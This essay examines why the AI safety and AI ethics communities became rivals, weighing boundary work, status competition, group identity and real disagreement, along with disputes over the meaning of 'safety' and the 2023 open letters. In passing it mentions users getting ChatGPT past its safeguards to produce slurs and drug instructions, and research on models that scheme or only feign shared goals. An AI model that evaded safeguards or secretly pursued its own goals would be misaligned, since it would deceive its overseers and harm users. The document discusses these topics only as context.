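# Why AI Safety and AI Ethics Became Rivals: Group Identity, Status and Boundary Work

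## The two communities and the rival explanations of their conflict

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who work on the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do. The AI safety community worries mainly about loss of control over advanced AI, its misuse, and catastrophe, including existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). The AI ethics community worries mainly about AI that companies and governments already use: whether it discriminates, who answers for its decisions, what it does to workers and who gains power from it. Members of both think companies are developing AI with too little care, yet they have often treated each other as opponents. The simplest explanation is that they disagree about AI, but theories from sociology and social psychology about rivalries between neighbouring groups suggest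 other causes, such as competition for money or loyalty to one's own side.

### Where each community comes from and how it works

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology. Typical questions are whether a program that screens job applicants or scores borrowers treats different groups equally, and whether people it rejects can appeal. Others concern the pay of workers who label training data, or whether anyone consented to the collection of that data. Researchers measure bias, interview the people a system affects, and involve them in its design. The field's two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both date from 2018. *Bridging the Gap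 in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counts 1,770 papers published at the two conferences by July 2025.

AI safety has a distant root in mid-twentieth-century control theory, but its present form owes more to people who set out to reduce existential risk. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, or from the rationalists, an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson recalled that Yudkowsky had been warning for more than twenty years that AI could kill everyone. Safety researchers study how to keep an AI from pursuing goals its designers never intended, and whether a model only pretends to share its designers' goals during training. Much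 of the work is technical. Some researchers study how neural networks compute their answers, while others attack models to find weak points or monitor the reasoning that models write down.

The safety community has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and its newest work appears as preprints and on forums such as LessWrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore had to collect their 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the output of individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. This also means that a researcher can spend years in one community without submitting a paper to reviewers from the other.

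The AI safety community's funding is unusually concentrated. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a survey of papers posted on LessWrong, found that 120 safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as a funder, while 10 acknowledged the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. The community is also small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has the equivalent of 620 full-time technical staff. Ethics researchers work in universities and at the large AI companies, where they often have to fight to get colleagues to take their work seriously, according to Piper's Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022).

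Critics on the ethics side describe the safety community as mostly highly educated white men from well-off, secular backgrounds, who for that reason overlook harms to other people. The demographic contrast may well be real, but the available data are poor and don't give a percentage gap between the two communities. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) cites earlier sources showing that women make up about 22% of the AI workforce, but that figure covers AI generally. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) gathered demographic data from about 125 safety researchers, a modest sample, and had no matching group of ethics researchers. *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* compares 381 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2020 with 14,179 from ten big computer science conferences. It relies on estimates of the researchers' gender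 and race, and its comparison group is computer science at large, not AI safety. Within AI ethics itself, Tafesse's *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, a year-long study for the research institute Data & Society, found that Black, Indigenous and other scholars of colour had done much to set the field's agenda but remained underrepresented at its conferences.

### Shared concerns and open hostility

The two agendas overlap a good deal. Piper pointed out that understanding a model's inner workings better helps show both when it misleads people and when it discriminates against them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concerns about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance in both literatures. Both communities want regulation and, according to Bristow and colleagues, support many of the same policy proposals.

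The blogger Scott Alexander made the practical case for an alliance in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Users had already bypassed the safeguards meant to stop it from producing racist slurs or instructions for cooking methamphetamine. He argued that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs, and that until they did, neither community would get what it wanted.

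Relations were bad by then. In August 2022 Piper had described "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other". In November Aaronson, some months into a year's leave at OpenAI, told the audience that the two communities "despise each other", and likened them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, the nearly identical splinter groups in a Monty Python film. The mathematician Häggström opens *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) with this remark, which he calls overly pointed, though with more truth in it than one might wish. Häggström gives the pair as "AI ethics" and "AI safety", but Aaronson's own transcript has "AI ethics and AI alignment", alignment being the problem of making an AI's goals match those of people. Aaronson's joke shows that a newcomer could notice the hostility within months, though not how many researchers felt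 it.

Each side's complaints are fairly stable. Ethics researchers object that the safety community neglects people AI is hurting now in favour of dangers that may never arrive, and that talk of all-powerful AI makes the companies that sell it look impressive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, conceded part of this in 2022, writing that some people who work on long-term policy tend to "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms. Safety researchers object that their critics dismiss the possibility of uncontrollable AI with ridicule instead of arguments. Many safety researchers also regard ethics work inside the big companies as public relations.

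Häggström expected the two sides to be equally keen to silence each other, but found that calls for the other community to give up public attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The examples Häggström found in the other direction were the occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky and a comparison by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called machines replacing humans the more serious threat but said that bias and discrimination also needed urgent attention. In Häggström's experience, safety researchers almost never complain about the work that ethicists do.

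That asymmetry is probably real, but it is a narrow measure of hostility. Häggström acknowledges belonging mostly to the safety side, and people may be more polite about ethics research in front of someone who also teaches it. The public relations charge that Piper reports is a complaint about the work. Bristow and colleagues also record ethics researchers' grievance that safety advocates dismiss their concerns as "pet issues" or mere arguments about status. A community that already has the attention of journalists and ministers has little reason to ask the other to stop talking.

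Häggström thinks the main source of conflict is competition, real or perceived, for attention and resources. If the total attention available for AI's effects on society is fixed, ethics loses whatever attention safety gains. But alarm about extinction might also make people more interested in AI's effects generally, and if enough of that interest spills over, ethics ends up with more attention than before. Häggström rightly treats which model is correct as an open empirical question, so the two communities may be fighting over a loss that has not occurred.

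### More than two camps

Häggström adds a third party, the accelerationists, who think that the greatest danger is excessive caution and that regulation will delay the benefits of AI. Any two of the three parties can be grouped against the third, and each grouping has its supporters. At a public debate in June 2023, the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who held that AI poses an existential risk. Häggström would prefer ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists. Émile Torres, a critic of AI safety, groups safety with accelerationism, arguing that both descend from the same futurist movements and that safety advocates will join the race to superintelligence once they think they can control it. The blog essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* imagines historians puzzling over how ethicists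 took safety people for accelerationists, accelerationists took safety people for ethicists, and safety people wanted to be friends with everybody. Its author belongs to the safety community, which may explain why the essay describes safety people as friendly to both sides.

Schneier (2023) counts three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, but that is still too few. Bristow and colleagues name about a dozen groups with outlooks of their own, including security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians, investors and people in the countries where most of the world lives. Justen's primer for journalists, *A guide to the AI tribes*, mentions an AI bill that put Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren on the same side. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded in June, Jasmine Sun, who follows these factions, described "AI populists" who see AI as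 another way for corporate elites to gather power, and who have expressed this view mostly through protests and votes against data centres.

Many researchers also work on one community's subject without belonging to either community. In the LessWrong survey, 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had backing from a safety organisation or funder that the survey tracked, compared with 150 of 954, or about 16%, in 2026. Most people who now write about AI safety may have no stake in the rivalry. Explanations of it therefore apply best to the core of each community, the people who would call themselves members and whom the other side would also call members.

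### Four explanations

The first explanation is boundary work, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for efforts to define some people, methods or questions as inside a legitimate field and others as outside it. On this account, the two communities are disputing who counts as an expert on the dangers of AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see boundary work in arguments about who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics.

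Status competition is rivalry over scarce recognition, funding and public attention. Piper's own guess was that it explains the conflict, because when attention feels scarce, people see a project they think is misguided as a threat that draws attention away from their own.

The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory holds that people favour their own groups because part of their self-esteem depends on those groups. On this account, researchers would disparage the rival community even when they had nothing to gain. The first version of *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), by Bristow and colleagues, referred to a "nascent, identity-based conflict", which the revised version changed to "an apparent conflict".

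On the substantive disagreement account, the rivalry follows from different beliefs and values, and group identity is secondary. Bristow and colleagues give this account good support. They think one root difference is the probability each side assigns to AI escaping human control, which safety researchers take seriously and ethics researchers consider negligible for the foreseeable future. They also find that the two sides' values differ, with safety researchers tending to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, and ethics researchers giving priority to people who are already badly off.

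Piper used climate science to argue that the fight was unnecessary. Researchers who study today's heat waves do not condemn those who model the worst cases for the end of the century, so a difference in time horizon cannot be enough to start a feud. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, posted under the title of Piper's report, argued that the comparison fails because bias is a bounded problem, whereas an AI with the wrong goals could do almost anything, and because climate policy has known solutions while alignment has none. The writer was unsure of this reasoning. A simpler difference is that both kinds of climate researcher accept the same physics, whereas ethics and safety researchers often disagree about whether the long-term danger exists. The climate comparison is consistent with scarcity as a cause of the conflict, but it does not rule out disagreement as a cause.

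The four accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Boundary work | Status competition | Social identity | Substantive disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who quarrels with whom?** | People who claim the same label or expertise | People who seek the same funders, journalists and officials | Visible members of opposite camps, even when they agree on the issue | People with different estimates of risk or different values, whatever their camp |
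| **What happens when money grows?** | The argument moves to whose work qualifies for it | Hostility eases if both gain, and worsens if one pulls ahead | Little changes | Little changes, apart from fewer disputes over budgets |
| **What happens when evidence about AI changes?** | Each side claims the new findings for its own field | The side that loses attention objects more loudly | Each side accepts what suits it | Views converge and hostility falls |
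| **Do alliances last?** | Until the partners must decide who has authority | As long as both gain from them | Only if members start to see themselves as one group | As long as the partners agree on the issue |
| **How do people treat researchers who work in both?** | They question their credentials | They welcome those who bring resources and resent those who take credit | They suspect them of disloyalty | They judge them by their arguments |

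### How to tell the explanations apart

All four explanations can be partly true, because one cause can lead to another. People who disagreed about extinction risk may first have gone to different conferences, where they made different friends and became loyal to them. A large funder may then have backed one side, and the other may have begun to notice the money it wasn't getting. Social differences could also have contributed to the disagreement, since Bristow and colleagues suspect that the differences in values come partly from differences in background and privilege. It makes more sense to ask how much of the hostility would remain if one of these causes went away than to look for a single cause.

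Most incidents don't help us choose between the explanations, because researchers usually share the opinions of their community. When a safety researcher attacks an ethics paper, for example, the attack fits every column of the table. The useful cases are people who disagree with their own community, such as an ethics researcher who thinks extinction risk is high. If that person gets along with safety researchers as well as they get along with each other, disagreement explains most of the hostility, but if the coldness persists, the cause is at least partly social.

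A better test would be to show researchers the same policy proposal, attributed half the time to a safety organisation and half the time to an ethics organisation, and compare their ratings. It would be hard to attribute a difference to the proposal's content. Even so, the result would not be conclusive, since a reader may reasonably take the sponsor's name as a clue to how the policy will work in practice.

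Growth in funding offers an imperfect test of status competition. If both communities' budgets grow, they might stop fighting over money but still fight over prestige, because they cannot both outrank each other.

Changes in the evidence are harder to use as a test. Häggström notes that as late as 2021 forecasts tended to put civilisation-changing AI decades away, and that by 2024 they often put it less than ten years away. On the substantive account, one might expect this shift to draw the sides together. But a researcher who regards the forecasts as hype doesn't count them as new evidence, and so has no reason to change position. The test is fair only if both sides say in advance what would change their minds. Bristow and colleagues recommend adversarial collaborations (joint studies by opponents) for this purpose.

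### Why a social cause does not refute a belief

Even if status or loyalty explained much of the hostility, that wouldn't show that the beliefs on either side are mistaken. To infer that they are would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by how people came to hold it. A geology student who accepts plate tectonics because all the lecturers do, for example, has a social reason for believing something true.

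Both communities come close to this mistake. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of futurist movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Torres and the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru then traced the movements' links to eugenics. That history may be a good reason to examine the movements' values closely, but it has no bearing on whether people could lose control of a highly capable machine.

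Häggström offers three psychological reasons why ethics researchers dismiss existential risk, though he calls them speculation. Speakers who habitually open with a joke about the *Terminator* films may end up believing that the subject is silly. People who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike. Finally, the safety side's longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously to what one should do today) may have given listeners the impression that the danger is remote.

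Häggström argues first that the risk is real and only then turns to psychology, so this is not quite the genetic fallacy. But the link between the two steps is weak. It rests on the judgement that ethics researchers rarely offer good counterarguments, and the only example given is one of Häggström's own debates.

The origins of a view matter to an outsider deciding whom to trust. If the members of a community would have reached the same view whether or not it was true, because their salaries or friendships depended on it, the number of people who hold it is poor evidence for it. The outsider then has to judge the arguments themselves, and a sociological explanation of the rivalry cannot replace them.

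## The dispute over what counts as AI safety

Boundary work is easiest to see in arguments over the word "safety". Nobody wants unsafe AI, so whoever defines the word influences which researchers ministers consult, which projects funders support and what a company must do before it can call a model safe. Gieryn developed the theory of boundary work from similar arguments over the word "science", and some tactics from two centuries ago are still used with little change.

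### How scientists drew the borders of science

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists publicly draw the border around science through the "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science". The characteristics may well be real, but scientists choose the ones that set them apart from a rival, often because authority or money is at stake. Gieryn took this approach because philosophers had failed to find a test that separates science from everything else, such as Karl Popper's rule that evidence must be able to refute a scientific theory. He pointed out that people manage without such a test. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics.

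The physicist John Tyndall, who ran the Royal Institution in London in the later nineteenth century, had two kinds of rival. One was the clergy, who had great influence over education and took credit when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid after public prayers. Tyndall supported a proposal to have the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and compare death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. He argued against the clergy by presenting science as useful and based on observable facts.

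Engineers were a different problem, because many Britons believed that practical men had built the railways and telegraphs without any help from scientists. Tyndall responded by presenting science as theoretical, concerned with causes nobody can see, and no more in need of a practical use than Homer's *Iliad*. This fits badly with his description of science as practical. Gieryn does not call Tyndall dishonest, though, because science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasized whichever aspect answered the rival he was facing.

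Tyndall was trying to expand scientists' authority into areas that others controlled. Gieryn expected boundary work in that situation and in two others. One is when members of a field expel rivals who claim to belong to it, using labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur", which Gieryn called monopolization. The other is when members of a profession protect its autonomy by blaming outsiders for the harm that comes from its work. In 1982, for example, the Reagan administration wanted tighter controls on scientific publication because the Soviet military might benefit from it. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that universities did basic research, which gave the Soviets very little, and so needed no controls. In the same report, the panel argued that basic research was essential to American technology and complained that its funding had stagnated.

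In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) later treated such disputes, including those over cold fusion and organic farming, as contests for credibility. In these contests, people redraw the borders of science so that the public will believe some claims and doubt others. This account fits AI well, since the safety and ethics communities both make claims about danger that most officials cannot check for themselves.

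### Widening the word and shutting people out

The best-known attempt to expand the term came from the ethics side. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science*. They argued that years of research had shown how people use unchecked digital technology to gain power and money at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. Making AI safe, they wrote, therefore "means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too" (quoted in Fearnley and Habli, 2025, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*). If Lazar and Nelson are right, people who have spent their careers working on discrimination are safety experts and should be included when governments discuss safety. As with Tyndall, their argument is a claim to authority that may also be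 true.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers each exclude the other side's work from AI safety. Safety researchers tend to do this through definitions. According to the Alignment Forum, a website where they discuss technical work, the site exists because powerful AIs with the wrong goals may be "the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". An influential research agenda from 2021 defines the field as work that makes machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Anyone who accepts these statements will probably think of bias as a minor topic, though neither statement attacks research on it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds that people often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to safety or as no part of it. Defining safety as a branch of engineering also excludes studies of who gains power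 from AI, however good they are.

Critics of the safety community are blunter. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI, attributes to it "deep ties to eugenics" and "utopian-apocalyptic fantasies". Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who has studied the community, referred in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, to its "speculative fears" and said that many researchers contest its work as "pseudo scientific". Computer scientists with no stake in AI ethics have often been just as dismissive. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to what one feels about a person "who's trying to recruit you to their religion". (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient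 Giving, which is also the largest funder of AI safety, so the outlet had little reason to exaggerate the scorn.)

Edinburgh's anatomists said much the same about phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. According to Gieryn, the anatomists complained in the early nineteenth century that phrenologists had a religious and political mission, that their theories were too vague to refute, and that they bypassed experts to appeal to popular audiences. George Combe, the city's leading phrenologist, replied that the experts could not judge fairly because most of them had already expressed their contempt. Combe failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to let phrenologists form a section. Physiologists meanwhile took over some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe to their ranks.

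Critics of AI safety also complain of ideology, speculation, and research posted on web forums without peer review. The anatomists were right about skulls, but people can use the same tactics against a correct theory, so the resemblance doesn't show that AI safety is a pseudoscience. Edinburgh's established scientists also had more power, because they controlled the lecture halls. Safety researchers have their own funders, training programmes and forums, so academics could deny them respect but not the means to work. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in academic venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

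Some of what critics write is ordinary criticism rather than boundary work, and a rough test is whether the target could do anything about it. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that safety researchers may be repeating the mistakes of scientists who, fifty years ago, overestimated apes' ability to learn language. Safety researchers can respond with better experiments, but no experiment can answer someone who dismisses their concerns as "fantasies". Ethics researchers are equally stuck when someone calls discrimination a distraction from the real problem.

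The protection of autonomy fits AI companies better than it fits either research community. Companies' frontier safety frameworks set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and *Whose Safety?* objects that companies design these frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. If safety is a technical matter of rare catastrophes, a company's own specialists are the natural judges of it, and outsiders have little standing to object. Company leaders also argue, according to Transformer, that they must build powerful AI before less responsible people do, which attributes the danger to others. Some researchers protect themselves in a similar way. Fearnley and Habli describe people who work on safe and responsible AI but do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism.

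### A study of the safety community's culture

The fullest sociological account of the AI safety community is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), by Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues. They ask how people develop and maintain the community, and conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The work began in 2022. Ahmed told Overthink that the team started from the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange went bankrupt that year.

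The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds forums about AI and the future of humanity. The student takes a job building language models, reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings, and one day notices that the community behind these choices also increasingly influences what companies, universities, journalists and policymakers believe about AI. The study then examines four mechanisms that spread the community's ideas. Forums and career advice bring people in and direct them towards useful jobs. Forecasts put dates and probabilities on future AI. Research papers, many without peer review, let members build on each other's work quickly. Prize competitions offer money for work on problems the community cares about. Members then carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

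Replies to the study have been mild. A LessWrong post of its abstract and introduction drew three comments, all about readability and formatting. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts the study's description, including the risk that a close-knit group will think alike, but notes that the study sets no standards for good research. It proposes its own code, which would require researchers to share their materials so that outsiders could challenge their claims.

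*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) provides the best test of the word "coherent". McLean interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected, although many still thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The real range of opinion is probably wider, because McLean chose only people who took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Ahmed and colleagues' study may also understate that range, because it started with people who had received money from one effective altruist fund and were likely to resemble each other. Their study is more convincing about that core group than about everyone who now publishes on AI safety.

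There are reasons to think the study by Ahmed and colleagues is itself boundary work. It appeared in a special issue called "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power", alongside Gebru and Torres's essay on TESCREAL. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can write in mainstream computer science. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine the ethics community in depth. A similar study of FAccT would surely find favourite books, career ladders and shared assumptions, and a reader who sees only one community described this way may conclude that only one has a culture. In the podcast interview, Ahmed said that universities and other institutions "quickly fell for this hype".

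However, a description that is useful to one side can still be accurate. When asked whether the safety community has distorted institutions such as think tanks and polling organisations, Ahmed says no, because its members use them just as their designers intended. Ahmed is therefore not treating them as impostors. The four mechanisms are easy to recognise, and none of the replies dispute them. I expect most safety researchers would see themselves in the imaginary student. The boundary work lies mainly in how the study is framed and used. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for instance, quote its statement that "AI safety practitioners are interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events" as evidence of what the field is about. Fearnley and Habli do the same, so a description by outside observers has become part of how the field is defined.

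### A definition wide enough for both

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Most safety researchers would probably agree with this, and an early agenda for the field, from 2016, was about "unintended and harmful behavior" of any kind. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice the field often uses a narrower definition. Their evidence, a selection of mission statements, papers and introductory posts, shows that the narrow usage is common among prominent people and organisations, but not how common it is among researchers at large.

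They then ask which definition would be best, and judge the candidates by two purposes. A good definition should explain why the field's central topics belong together. Much safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained such things. A definition that covers only catastrophes would split this research, but one that covers only engineering would exclude philosophical arguments that AI agents may seek power, one of the safety community's founding worries.

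A good definition should also help to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent with one that considers only catastrophes and one that accepts only engineering methods. They conclude that the first would do best, because the other two automatically pass over some useful projects and experts. They also note that the catastrophic definition allows gatekeeping. If two teams ran much the same experiment on a current model, only the team that linked its results to more dangerous future systems would be doing safety research under that definition, and in practice the people who make that link already belong to the community.

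The comparison is less decisive than it looks. A community that ranks projects by the harm they prevent will beat a restricted one almost by construction, but members of a real community can only estimate those rankings, and their estimates will differ for the same reasons that the two communities differ now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. They also suspect that it would not come out ahead on its merits, which many safety researchers deny. Their argument leaves out the benefits of a narrow field, which can train people in a common method and protect long-shot projects that a general panel would reject.

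The definition also would not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions about legitimate power, justice for people whom AI has harmed, and transparency as a value in itself are not mainly about reducing harm. An ethics researcher might therefore see the offer as a way for AI safety to absorb the part of the field that fits and exclude the rest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical proposals are easier to accept. They want conferences to include both kinds of research, AI companies to have no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders to pay for projects that never mention catastrophe.

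### How the word grew

Fearnley and Habli trace how the meaning of "safety" has changed, rather than defend a definition. They use the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, the gradual widening of words connected with harm. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. Its meaning later expanded vertically, to milder acts such as unrepeated or unintentional ones, and horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as online intimidation or shunning a colleague at work.

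Their baseline is safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars, aircraft and industrial equipment. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and harm to health traditionally means death, injury or severe psychological damage. They argue that in AI, the meaning of "safety" has crept vertically to include emotional wellbeing, for example when a chatbot makes its users dependent on it, and horizontally to include both systemic injustice and existential risk.

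On this account, engineers used the word "safety" long before either community did. But the phrase "AI safety" owes much to people worried about catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase, and Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the fear behind it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. Each side can therefore give an honest history in which the other is the intruder, depending on whether it starts with the word or the phrase.

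Broadening the meaning of "safety" has benefits. When "safe" can mean many things, a developer who uses the word has to specify which harms the system is safe from, and for whom. But the word can also become overloaded and vague. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas, who then directed an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and find ways to keep laid-off workers. Tasioulas was an ethicist arguing for a narrower meaning of safety, which does not fit a simple story in which each community tries to enlarge its own territory.

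Governments can also change what counts as AI safety without consulting either community. When the UK government set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the "safety-relevant properties" of AI.

### Can both communities share the word?

People sometimes cooperate without agreeing on what they are cooperating about. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied this in 1989 through the early history of a zoology museum at Berkeley. Amateur collectors and professional zoologists both used its specimens, field notes and maps, but for different purposes. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, which have to be flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing.

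Wang argues that "safety" is a boundary object and compares two American documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House paper from 2022, lists discrimination and bias among the harms that safe systems must avoid, and recommends independent audits and limits on data use. It covers harms that arise when a system operates normally. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, was aimed at models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. A model could therefore satisfy either document and still cause the harms covered by the other, whether by discriminating against job applicants or by helping someone cause a disaster.

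This contrast shows that the word "safety" is flexible, but it is weak evidence that its meaning is stable. Unlike a museum specimen, which stays the same whatever the collector thinks it is for, "safety" has no fixed core beyond the idea that something bad should not happen. The word works best in documents that can list everyone's concerns side by side. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, covered civil rights, disruption to jobs, biological weapons and foreign actors' training of AI models, so people from either community could find their own concerns in it. A law that imposes duties on developers has to state which harms count. Legislators can include both kinds of harm, but the detailed clauses then determine what developers must do, and the word "safety" adds little.

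Because the word "safety" is flexible, both communities also end up with allies they did not choose. Wang points out that US export controls on advanced chips, which are mostly about competition with China, become a safety measure once people fear what China might do with powerful AI. People then overlook the possibility that the competition itself makes catastrophe more likely. At the British summit, Vice President Kamala Harris used the safety community's word for the gravest risks, "existential", to argue for the ethics community's priorities. She asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner are not existential for the woman they threaten.

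### When people stop defending a boundary

Gieryn's theory describes well how people draw boundaries, but it is poor at predicting when they will drop them. The National Academy panel separated basic from applied science to escape controls and blurred the two to ask for money, and the theory accounts for both moves. It can likewise explain whatever safety researchers do, since shutting ethicists out counts as monopolising authority and welcoming them in counts as expanding it. Predicting which will happen requires knowing beforehand what each side expects to gain, and the theory does not supply that.

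Universities have become more receptive to AI safety. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science, and applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. This seems to have happened because AI became much more capable and students wanted to study its risks, as the substantive disagreement account would predict. Gieryn's account of Edinburgh could instead have led one to expect academics to keep excluding safety researchers or to absorb their most attractive ideas, since the anatomists' side did both. Status and money may also have helped AI safety gain ground in universities. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why academics were taking up the study of models' inner workings, a popular branch of safety research. Their reasons included that "there is free pizza", that students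 need advisers and that funders need someone to give grants to.

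## The open letters of 2023

In the spring of 2023 the quarrel between the two communities became front-page news. Within ten weeks safety advocates published two open letters, and ethics researchers answered both. Each side put its demands in writing, and the demands overlapped enough that the anger between the two sides needs explaining. Social identity theory offers an explanation.

### From March to June

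The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) with advice from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter, dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree on this quickly. Someone shared the text on social media before the institute was ready, and strangers added false signatures, including Xi Jinping's, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. On 29 March Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565.

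The institute supported its opening claim, that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity", with a single footnote citing work from both communities. The footnote lists a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which criticised the biases and environmental impact of large language models at FAccT in 2021, ahead of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Google had pushed out one of the paper's co-authors, Timnit Gebru, in December 2020 in a dispute over it, though Google gives a different account.

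Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell did not want the citation. On 31 March they replied with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

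A month later the argument turned to Geoffrey Hinton's conduct. He had left Google to warn about AI, and on 2 May he was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Rolling Stone India contrasted his reception with that of Gebru, who had warned about language models two years before they were widely used. Fortune (2023) reported on 3 May that Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out when Gebru lost her job. More than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition on Gebru's behalf, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), so open support had been possible, though perhaps risky. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee and now president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company that Hinton "didn't really show up" for Gebru and Mitchell. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

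Hinton had also told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker called it "stunning" that anyone would say this about harms that Black people, women and disabled people were already suffering (quoted in Hasnain, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*). On 8 May, sixteen women and nonbinary experts in digital rights complained in a letter that journalists relied on wealthy white men to explain the dangers of AI. They took up Hinton's language, writing that for people who lose financial services to a biased program "the risk is existential" (announced in Free Press, *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, 2023).

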